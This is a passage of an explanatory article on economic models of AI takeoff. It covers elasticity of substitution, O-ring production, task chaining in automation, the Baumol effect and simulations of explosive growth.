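# Weakest-link and substitutable capabilities in models of AI takeoff

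## What does it mean for the weakest capability to set the pace?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human work to far exceeding human abilities. The term also refers to the speed of that change. Writers disagree about where the period begins and ends. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines it as the period from a threshold of capability, often "human-level", to superintelligence, and calls a takeoff soft if it lasts years or decades. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (by economic value in 2020) and AI that could automate all of them. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares several definitions, including one by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that is based on world output. He defines takeoff as slow if output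 doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

A definition of takeoff that starts at "human-level" AI fits best if AI reaches human level at everything at about the same time. If AI becomes superb at some tasks while it remains poor at others, there is no single moment when it reaches human level, and it makes more sense to count the tasks it can do, as Davidson does. It then matters a great deal how much the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from the tasks it can.

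Suppose an AI writes code very well but cannot judge which experiment to run. A researcher at an AI company spends half of each project choosing experiments and half programming, and the AI makes the programming a hundred times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 50 days of choosing and half a day of programming, so the researcher finishes 1.98 times as many projects. Another hundredfold improvement in programming would raise that figure only to 1.9998, so the pace now depends on judgment, which the AI lacks.

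But if code costs almost nothing, the company's researchers can also choose experiments less carefully and try every plausible one. The strong ability then makes up for the weak one, at least until the company runs out of computing power for the experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that research may be held back by a shortage of human labor, if AI agents lack "taste", and also by a shortage of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) draws a more general contrast between "weakest link" production, where progress halts when one input stalls, and the "strongest link" case, where several routes lead to better AI and only one of them has to work.

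### The elasticity of substitution

Economists make this contrast precise with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, a firm that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. The firm keeps its mix the same if σ = 0, but if σ is very high, even a small change in price makes it switch almost entirely to the input that became cheaper.

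The usual formula is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". For a strong input S and a weak input W it reads:

Y = [a·Sʳ + (1 − a)·Wʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a is the weight of the strong input, a number between 0 and 1. The recipe is to raise each input to a power, take the weighted average, and then undo the power. (Many papers on takeoff write ρ for r and quote that number instead; a ρ of −0.5 is a σ of two thirds.)

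Three familiar rules are special cases of the formula. As σ falls to 0, output becomes the minimum of the two inputs, which economists call Leontief production. For example, four wheels and one chassis make one car, and so do forty wheels and one chassis. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. As σ goes to infinity, the inputs simply add up, and a unit of one input can always replace the same amount of the other.

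If two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Suppose the strong input then rises to 100 while the weak one stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, r is −1, so the formula averages the reciprocals, 0.01 and 1, to get 0.505, and takes the reciprocal of that to get an output of 1.98. The earlier example of the researcher with the fast programmer follows the same formula, because the speeds of two jobs done one after the other combine this way. At σ = 2, r is 1/2, so the formula averages the square roots, 10 and 1, to get 5.5, and squares that to get 30.25. The table gives the same calculation for other values of σ, and for a strong input that only doubles or that grows a millionfold.

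| σ | Strong input at 2 | Strong input at 100 | Strong input at 1,000,000 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 250,500 | none |
| Infinite (addition) | 1.50 | 50.5 | about 500,000 | none |

The ceiling in the last column appears whenever σ is below one. r is then negative, so the strong input's term shrinks toward zero as the input grows. Output approaches W·[1/(1 − a)]^(σ/(1 − σ)), which for equal weights and a weak input of 1 is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the function without weights. In that form, if output of every task but one is infinite, total output equals the output of the remaining task. For a given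 σ, the ceiling rises only with more of the weak input or less weight on it. At σ = 0.5, cutting the weak input's weight from a half to a tenth raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. Automation can reduce this weight by moving tasks from people to machines.

Suppose the strong input grows by 50% a year and the weak one by 2%. If σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and output growth falls toward 2% in the long run. If σ is above one, they are substitutes, and output growth rises toward 50%. At exactly one, with equal weights, output growth stays at about 24%. The weakest capability therefore eventually sets the pace at any σ below one, not just near zero, but this may take a long time. At σ = 0.9, with equal weights and the weak input held fixed, a millionfold rise in the strong input increases output 88-fold, still far below the ceiling of 512-fold, and growth during that rise would be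 very fast.

Complementarity also affects how income is divided among inputs. When σ is below one and an input becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its use rises, so its share of income shrinks. Jones and Tonetti give computers as an example. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as a σ below one predicts. The fit is not perfect, since the share rose during the late 1990s, and the figures mostly describe computers running ordinary software, which could not replace a researcher's judgment.

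### Four levels at which the question arises

The question of how easily one input can substitute for another applies to the steps of a single task, the tasks that make up AI research, research labor and computing power, and the sectors of an economy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can differ at each of these levels.

Steps within a task often cannot stand in for one another at all. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. They model such work as a sequence in which every step is necessary for a unit of output, so σ between steps is zero, and excellent drafting does nothing for missing data. A human and an AI can replace each other at a given step, but the steps cannot replace each other. (O-ring production,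 a close relative, multiplies the quality levels of the steps.)

The tasks within AI research are one level up. Older growth models add all researchers together into one quantity of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore treats research as a range of tasks with σ below one, so that many weak researchers do not add up to a strong one. Within each task, however, the model still assumes that quantity can substitute for quality, so an AI that does the task outstandingly counts the same as one that does it adequately and cheaply. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole, but it is easier to accept for a single task.

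Even perfect researchers need computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ between research compute and cognitive labor in AI research. In their baseline model, the two inputs are strong substitutes. When they account for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ is about zero, meaning the inputs can barely substitute for each other. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive.

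At the level of sectors, the scarce input may be physical rather than cognitive. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* traces how an economy would expand after full automation and finds that energy production is the slowest to scale of the sectors critical for growth. Even with full reinvestment, it cannot double within the first two years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* says that Davidson's model has separate CES functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research, and Davidson does not expect the same bottleneck in all three. The Open Philanthropy report's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI for every cognitive task, without additional machinery, would raise GDP about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold.

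An economy or sector can have flexibility that its individual firms or plants lack. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, a CES function describes an economy made up of firms whose steps have a σ of zero. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated that σ between labor and capital for the whole US manufacturing sector is 0.5 to 0.7. This figure reflects both changes in the mix of labor and capital within plants and shifts in production between plants that use different mixes. It can't be used to infer how well one research task replaces another.

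### Why σ is hard to know in advance

With the equal weights of the example above, doubling one input while the other stays fixed raises output to 1.40 if σ is 0.9 and to 1.41 if σ is 1. Ordinary measurement error would hide that difference. After a millionfold increase, however, output is 88 at σ = 0.9 and 1,000 at σ = 1, and only σ = 0.9 implies a ceiling. Economists usually estimate σ from prices and quantities instead of output, but the same difficulty arises. If the relative price of an input halves, its relative use rises by a factor of 1.87 at σ = 0.9 and 2 at σ = 1.

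Takeoff models need σ over a much wider range than the data cover. Forethought notes that estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed amount of hardware, would raise cognitive labor by several orders of magnitude. Economists like the CES function for its convenient theoretical properties, but Forethought knows of no good empirical case for that exact shape, let alone a test of it so far outside the observed range. This weakens confident claims of a low ceiling and, equally, forecasts that rely on there being no ceiling.

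Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods than over a year or so. Forethought cites an explanation that Jones proposed in 2003, that firms cannot do much with a sudden influx of workers at first but later invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganize research in days or weeks, in which case the long-run σ would apply almost at once. That holds only if the reorganization needs little of the scarce input. If finding a new way to do research takes many large experiments, a shortage of compute would slow the reorganization too.

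Modelers lack direct evidence on σ between tasks. According to Tadepalli, calibrated models of AI-driven growth set it at 0.5 to 0.67, drawing on estimates of substitution between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates can only be an upper bound on σ between tasks, because firms also hand more tasks to machines when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labor look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, and varies it from 0 to 0.83. In the two-input example, the ceiling is 1.35 for σ = 0.3, between 2 and about 4 for σ from 0.5 to 0.67, and about 29 for σ = 0.83.

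Another limitation of the estimates is that they measure what happens when a firm hires more workers. Forethought objects that this leaves out workers becoming smarter or thinking faster, which is a large part of what AI progress would bring. A better researcher may get more out of the same compute by designing better experiments, in a way that ten more average researchers would not.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to commit to a formula, because they think it is unclear how human researchers, AI capabilities and experimental compute combine. They propose measuring how much faster algorithms improve when AI capabilities rise slightly. This avoids the long extrapolation, but the measurement holds only for the mix of inputs at the time. In their example, two algorithms are both necessary, their compute requirements add together, and AI helps to improve only one of them. As that one gets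 better, further gains in it add less and less to overall efficiency, and an acceleration that was self-sustaining at first stalls unless AI starts to improve the other one too.

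## How can one weak step ruin the whole product?

The CES function deals with amounts, such as hours of labor or units of compute. Much work also depends on quality, because a mistake in one step can destroy the value of good work in the others. The standard model of this problem is Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one kind, the O-rings (rubber seals), malfunction. Kremer also notes that garments with slight imperfections sell at half price, and that a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

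### Multiplied quality

Kremer considers a product that requires n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker performs it. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

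Here k is capital, α is its exponent, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and perfect work. The term in brackets distinguishes this model from others. A product with 100 steps, each done at 99% quality, keeps only about 37% of its value, and one with 20 steps at 95% keeps about 36%. Small improvements matter just as much, since at 99.9% per step the 100-step product keeps 90% of its value. People often use the same arithmetic to explain why AI agents fail at long tasks.

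These figures assume, as Kremer does, that different workers make mistakes independently. If a single cause made all 100 steps fail together, 99% of the products would be perfect. The figures also depend on the number of steps, which is partly a matter of description. Kremer notes that a waiter's work can count as one task at 97% quality, or as three tasks (taking orders, bringing the food and handling payment) at about 99% each. A product becomes more fragile when more things can go wrong with it, as with a car compared to a bicycle, but not when the same work is described in finer detail.

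In this model, a firm cannot make up for low-skilled workers by hiring more of them. Kremer gives the examples of advertising copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks, where two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. The firm can make more products by running more copies of the whole process, but the products will be no better.

Multiplication also explains why good workers end up working with other good workers. Suppose a product has two steps, and two workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.5. Two mixed pairs produce 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. If the good workers form one pair and the weak workers the other, the pairs produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total. A firm that already has a good worker gains the most from hiring another, so it makes the highest offer. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. By the same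 reasoning, a better AI for one step is worth most to an organization whose other steps are already reliable.

If the quality of all workers in two tasks halves, say in machine maintenance and accounting, production falls by 75%. The payoff to skill in any other task also falls by 75%, so people have less reason to train for those tasks.

Kremer's evidence is a set of broad patterns, such as large income gaps between countries and rich countries' specialization in complicated products, and he acknowledges that each may have other causes. Matching good workers with good workers requires only that skill in one task raise the value of skill in another, not that the skills strictly multiply. The patterns are therefore better evidence for the general idea than for the exact formula.

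### Why O-ring production is not a CES function with a low σ

The O-ring model multiplies the quality levels of the steps, which makes it a Cobb-Douglas function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1, not an extreme case of complements with σ near zero. If one step's quality halves and another's doubles, output stays the same. But quality cannot exceed 100%, so improving a step that is already strong can do little to offset a weak one. Raising a step from 99% to 100% only makes up for a fall from 50% to 49.5% in another step.

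Strong steps cannot make up for a weak one because q is capped at 1. Without the cap, a step with a q of 2 would fully cancel one with a q of 0.5. In a later part of the paper, on education, Kremer allows q to exceed 1 for mathematical convenience and notes that it then no longer means a share of maximum value.

The next table applies three formulas to a product with 20 equally weighted steps. An output of 1 means that every step is at 100%.

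| Levels of the 20 steps | O-ring | CES with σ = 0.5 | Minimum (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One at 50%, the rest at 100% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| One at 50%, the rest at 10,000% | impossible | 9.1 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the O-ring product loses most of its value even though no step is especially weak. Small faults accumulate under this rule but not under the other two, so improving any step helps. If an AI perfects 19 of the 20 steps and leaves the last at 95%, O-ring output rises from 0.36 to 0.95, while the minimum does not change. The weak step becomes the only constraint once the others have no faults left to remove.

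With σ below one, a scarce input limits total output, whereas in the O-ring model the limit applies to the value of each unit, and a firm can still make more units. That helps little if the product is a space shuttle. But if a lab can run a computer program a thousand times and discard the failed runs, a success rate of 37% may be tolerable.

The phrase "weak link" covers both kinds of model. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later theory of income differences between countries, relies on complementary inputs. In this theory, trouble at one point in a production chain reduces output substantially because other inputs are poor replacements. An estimate of σ is relevant to that kind of weak link, but it doesn't show how often a single error spoils a product.

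### What happens when a machine takes over some of the steps

In Kremer's basic model, each worker performs one task at a fixed quality. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead gives one worker many tasks and a fixed amount of time to divide among them. If a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

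*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out a simple version in which the quality of a manual task is proportional to the hours the worker spends on it. Suppose a job has four tasks, and the worker has eight hours and adds one point of quality per hour. Spending two hours on each task yields 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 units of output. A machine then becomes available that can do any of the tasks at quality 2, the same as the worker.

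| Tasks automated | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output | Value of one more hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 37.9 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | none | 16 | 0 |

Automating two tasks quadruples output, although the machine is no better at them than the worker was. If the firm automates just one task, even a machine worse than the worker raises output, as long as its quality is above 0.84, which is 42% of the worker's original quality.

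Gans and Goldfarb derive three results, all of which appear in this example. First, automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm can't decide about each task separately. Here the first machine adds 22 units, the second adds 26 and the third adds nothing. Second, a firm may adopt several machines at once. Suppose a unit of output sells for $1 and each machine rents for $23. One machine adds only $22 of output, but two add $48 for $46 in rent. As the quality of the machines rises smoothly past about 1.97, the firm goes straight from no machines to two. Third, labor income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to the worker become more valuable. One more hour of work is worth 8 units at the start, 16 once machines do half the tasks, and nothing when they do all four.

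Pay may not follow this path exactly. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

The simple version has no cap on quality, but a cap would limit the gains. Suppose a worker performs each of four tasks at 90%, and quality cannot exceed 100%. Total quality is 66%. If a machine takes over one task at 90% and the worker perfects the other three, the total rises to 90%, and further focus adds nothing. For AI research, the gains depend heavily on whether human judgment keeps improving as people get more time for it. A researcher whose AI writes all the code can spend each saved hour either thinking harder about one experiment or starting another project.

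### Why average exposure misleads

Many studies of AI and employment calculate how "exposed" an occupation is. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* quotes a widely used definition, under which a task is exposed if access to a language model would reduce the time it takes by at least 50%. Analysts then average over the tasks in a job, and readers often take a score of 80% to mean that 80% of the job will disappear, which treats the tasks as separable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such linear measures overstate displacement when tasks are complements. In the four-task example, machines take over half the job and the worker's time doubles in value.

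The article compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant has a high exposure score but performs at least seven or eight complementary tasks, so automating data analysis and slides leaves more time for clients. The driver has a lower score, but the job consists mostly of one task. A firm also has much more to gain from spending $10 million to automate a task when that task is the last one keeping a person in the job than when 19 others remain.

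According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that automation had a 94% chance of replacing accountants and auditors. About a decade later, the United States had 1.6 million of them, and official projections show 5% growth through 2034 and a 6% decline for bookkeeping clerks. This fits the idea that clerks' tasks separate easily and accountants' tasks don't, but demand for audits or the legal duty to sign them could also explain the numbers.

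*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason to distrust a count of tasks. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest, as a programmer might keep writing code in order to judge it. Automating the remaining tasks in the cluster brings a larger gain. This makes it hard to forecast takeoff from the share of research tasks that AI can do, because the next 10% of tasks may be worth far more, or far less, than the previous 10%.

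### Handing neighboring steps to AI together

In the task-chaining model of Demirer and colleagues, the order of the steps also matters. When an AI performs a single step, a person has to check the result, but when it performs several consecutive steps, the person checks only the final output. If that check fails, the AI starts the whole chain again. Adding a step to a chain saves the time a person would have spent on that step but makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

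Their main example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and the AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of human time in total. If the AI does all three, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%. A person then has to check the final output about 3.9 times on average, at 4 units per check, for a total of 15.6 units. Giving the AI the second step saves time even though it fails at that step 70% of the time, because a person who took over the second step would also have to do or check the time-consuming first step.

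This result depends on quick checking. It assumes that a check takes the same time however long the chain is, and that the AI's attempts take no time. Demirer and colleagues note that the mechanism would still work if longer chains took moderately longer to check or if the attempts took a moderate amount of time. But if each check at the second and third steps in this example took 10 units, the full chain would take 39, the same as doing everything by hand.

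Another of their examples compares two orderings of the same four steps, two easier for AI and two harder. When easy and hard steps alternate, the best plan uses no AI and costs 28 units. When the two easy steps are adjacent, the AI does both, and the cost falls to about 24. An average exposure score would be the same in both cases.

Chaining also makes the returns to better AI uneven. Demirer and colleagues model a workflow with one easy and one hard step, and raise the AI's general quality smoothly from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, uses it for the easy step alone up to about 0.92, and then hands both steps to the AI. At each threshold, the gain from a small improvement in quality jumps. A long period of modest benefits can therefore be followed by a sudden reorganization.

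Data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude fit the model. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI performs sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. Their database of occupations does not record task order, so they used a language model to supply it, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. The finding supports clustering but does not show how large the savings are.

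### What the models hold fixed

Kremer's basic formula allows only one attempt at each step. He mentions an exception, an airplane with a backup pilot. If each pilot fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, both fail only 1% of the time, so in this case two mediocre workers equal one very good one. The best matching is also reversed, with the strongest pilot flying with the weakest. Demirer and colleagues allow unlimited retries but assume a person can always recognize a successful attempt.

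Firms may also change the product. Kremer lets them choose how many steps to include. A manufacturer can build a simple $150 video recorder or an $800 machine with a timer and automatic removal of commercials, and firms with less skilled workers choose the simpler design. That choice changes the number of steps without regard to which one is weak, but a firm that uses AI could look for a design that avoids the step the AI does badly. Demirer and colleagues exclude this possibility by holding the set of steps fixed.

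Some steps are also optional, but the O-ring formula gives a skipped step a quality of zero, which makes the whole product worthless. Suppose a report takes 20 steps, with 19 done at 95% quality and the chart design done at 50%. Its total quality is 19%. If the report without charts is worth 90% as much as one with perfect charts, leaving them out raises the total to 34%. Skipping a step improves the product whenever the product keeps more of its value without that step than it would after a bad attempt.

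## If AI masters most tasks, do the rest hold back the economy?

An economy can't do without food, electricity or care for the sick the way a firm can sometimes leave out a step it does badly. If AI made most other things almost free, people would still pay for these, and economic growth might come to depend on how fast these essentials improved.

### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol described a version of this problem in 1967. He observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower sectors, perhaps including many services, grow as a share. This is called Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect.

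Suppose 100 people work in an economy whose consumers want exactly one service with every manufactured good. At first each worker can produce either one good or one service, so 50 people work in each sector. Productivity in manufacturing then rises ninefold. Ten people now make 90 goods, and the other 90 people provide 90 services. Output is 1.8 times its original level, and services employ 90% of the workforce. Even if manufacturing needed no workers at all, output could only double.

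Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one. The machines' share of income rises when they take over more tasks but falls when they become more plentiful, as any input's share does when σ is below one.

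In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy settles into steady growth of 2% a year, and the machines' share of income levels off at about a third. The share of tasks done by people approaches zero, but people still earn about two thirds of GDP because their tasks are essential and expensive. Long-run growth in this case equals the fraction of remaining human tasks automated each year, divided by (1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of those tasks a year gives 2% growth.

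The result holds only if automation is fairly slow. Aghion and colleagues mention in a footnote that above a certain pace, which depends on how much the economy invests, the machines' share of income goes to 100%. From then on, building more machines is enough to keep the economy growing.

They apply the same reasoning to research. If AI automates part of the research process and then stops automating more, researchers remain the scarce input, and the long-run growth rate usually returns to its earlier level. If AI keeps automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently higher.

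Explosive growth is harder to get, and with σ below one it requires machines to do every task. At σ = 1, partial automation can be enough. Under some parameter values, automating half the tasks in production and half of those in research is sufficient. Economists often use "explosive" to mean that income becomes infinite at a finite date. Income can't actually become infinite, so in practice growth would speed up until it reached a limit that the model leaves out.

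### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti used a model of this kind to measure what automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. Either a machine or a person can do each task, firms choose whichever is cheaper, and the tasks combine with a σ of 0.3. A firm switches to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does.

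Labor productivity in the US private business sector, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023. Part of this growth came from automation, which lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. The rest came from people getting better at their tasks and from other improvements. Separating the two parts requires knowing which tasks machines took over and how quickly.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labor, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Evolution refined human walking and vision over millions of years but did nothing to prepare people for chess. The assumption matters because automation would have contributed less if firms had started with the tasks that use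 little labor.

To estimate the pace of automation, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, in what they call a "heroic measurement". The tool listed essential tasks in each sector and estimated, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By its estimates, machines did 33% of private business tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

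At σ = 0.3, a rate of 1.7% accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points of annual growth in labor productivity. Labor productivity actually grew 2.3% a year, so people's improvement and everything else together contributed roughly −0.1% a year at most. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional labor and capital do not explain, was 1.2% a year. Without further automation, at least 87% of that growth would have disappeared, and productivity would have risen by about 12% over the whole period instead of about 140%.

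The size of the loss varies a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Annual growth from people and other sources (at most) | Machines' annual lead over people (at least) | Productivity growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

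A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The row for σ = 0.5 also implies that people and all other sources of growth together got worse by at least 0.9% a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower or ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation. If the true pace was half its estimate, machines had almost no lead, and the finding largely disappears. The 87% therefore depends heavily on a language model's estimates. It has also changed between versions of the paper. A February summary by Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

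The figure also depends on what counts as a contribution of automation. It includes all the progress machines made after they took over a task. If only the moment of the switch counts, the contribution is zero. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much growth comes from new firms, which depends on how long Apple and Google count as new. The choice of starting year matters for the same reason. For motor vehicles, retail and software, they froze automation in 1987 instead of 1950, and the loss was 50% to 57%.

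If the estimate is roughly right, AI that only improves at a fixed set of tasks will add little to growth, and most of the gain will come from AI that keeps learning new tasks. Making AI write code a thousand times faster without teaching it new tasks would be like freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950, when it covered a third of the work, and improving only the machines that did those tasks.

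### What perfect performance at some tasks is worth

The same model gives a simple formula for the most AI can add by mastering part of the economy. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at a group of tasks that makes up a share s of total costs today, while everything else stays the same.

In the CES function, output raised to the power r is a sum of terms, one for each group of tasks. In a competitive market, a group's share of costs equals its term's share of the sum. With σ below one, the perfected group's term falls to zero, which leaves (1 − s) of the original sum:

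(new output)ʳ = (1 − s) · (old output)ʳ

Taking the power of 1/r on both sides gives

new output / old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Cost share of the perfected tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all labor) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 85% | 2.3 | 6.7 | 296 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

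Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. That share covers only companies that publish software, not programmers at banks and car makers, so the figure for all programming would be higher.

Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where AI perfects all cognitive work. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that cognitive work accounts for half of this, or a third of GDP. The gain is 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3 they report 18%, although the formula gives closer to 19%. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) described a chain with 20 links, 17 of which become infinitely strong. If the links all cost the same, this corresponds to the 85% row of the table.

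The calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. Half the workforce would be free, and some could move into the remaining human tasks. If all of them did, and performed as well as the people already there, the labor available for those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3, not 19%, and would double at σ = 0.5. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, but over a decade or two the higher figures seem more relevant than the lower ones.

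Even these higher gains come only once. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which would raise productivity in the tasks AI doesn't yet do.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model through a feedback loop. Part of each year's output funds research, the resulting ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This raises output, which funds more research. They run the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the private business sector. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

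In the private business version, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant. This version has three variants, in which machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of the tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The variants lead to very different economies in the end, but their paths look the same for the next 75 years.

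In the computer-industry version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. This simulation starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice what the United States has now, so it has already run ahead of the real economy. Jones later presented a faster variant called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13%, and summed up the results as growth that "could indeed explode — but slowly!" (In the working paper of the same name, Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks.)

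Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If Φ is above one, growth explodes. In the private business version, people improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7% and total growth is 3%, including 1% population growth. This puts Φ just below one. For the computer industry, Φ is about two. Changing only σ in the approximation, to 0.5, raises the private business figure to 1.3. If historical trends continued, they would then lead to an explosion there too, though perhaps a distant one. The long-run forecast therefore depends on a difference in σ that economists can hardly measure.

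For the next few decades, however, the speed of automation matters more. Both simulations use a σ of 0.3, so the difference between growth of 2.5% in 2075 and an explosion before 2060 comes from how fast machines improve.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) explains why AI researchers and company heads expect large economic effects within decades or even years, while economists publish much lower estimates. Coey writes that economists treat weak links as a serious constraint on growth. The simulations suggest that a belief in weak links explains only part of the disagreement, since the same σ is compatible with very different forecasts.

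### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, take a more general approach, modelling the economy as a network of research fields in which progress in one raises productivity in others. For instance, better AI can help design better chips, which run more AI. They call this a technological feedback loop. The model also has an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, because new ideas become harder to find.

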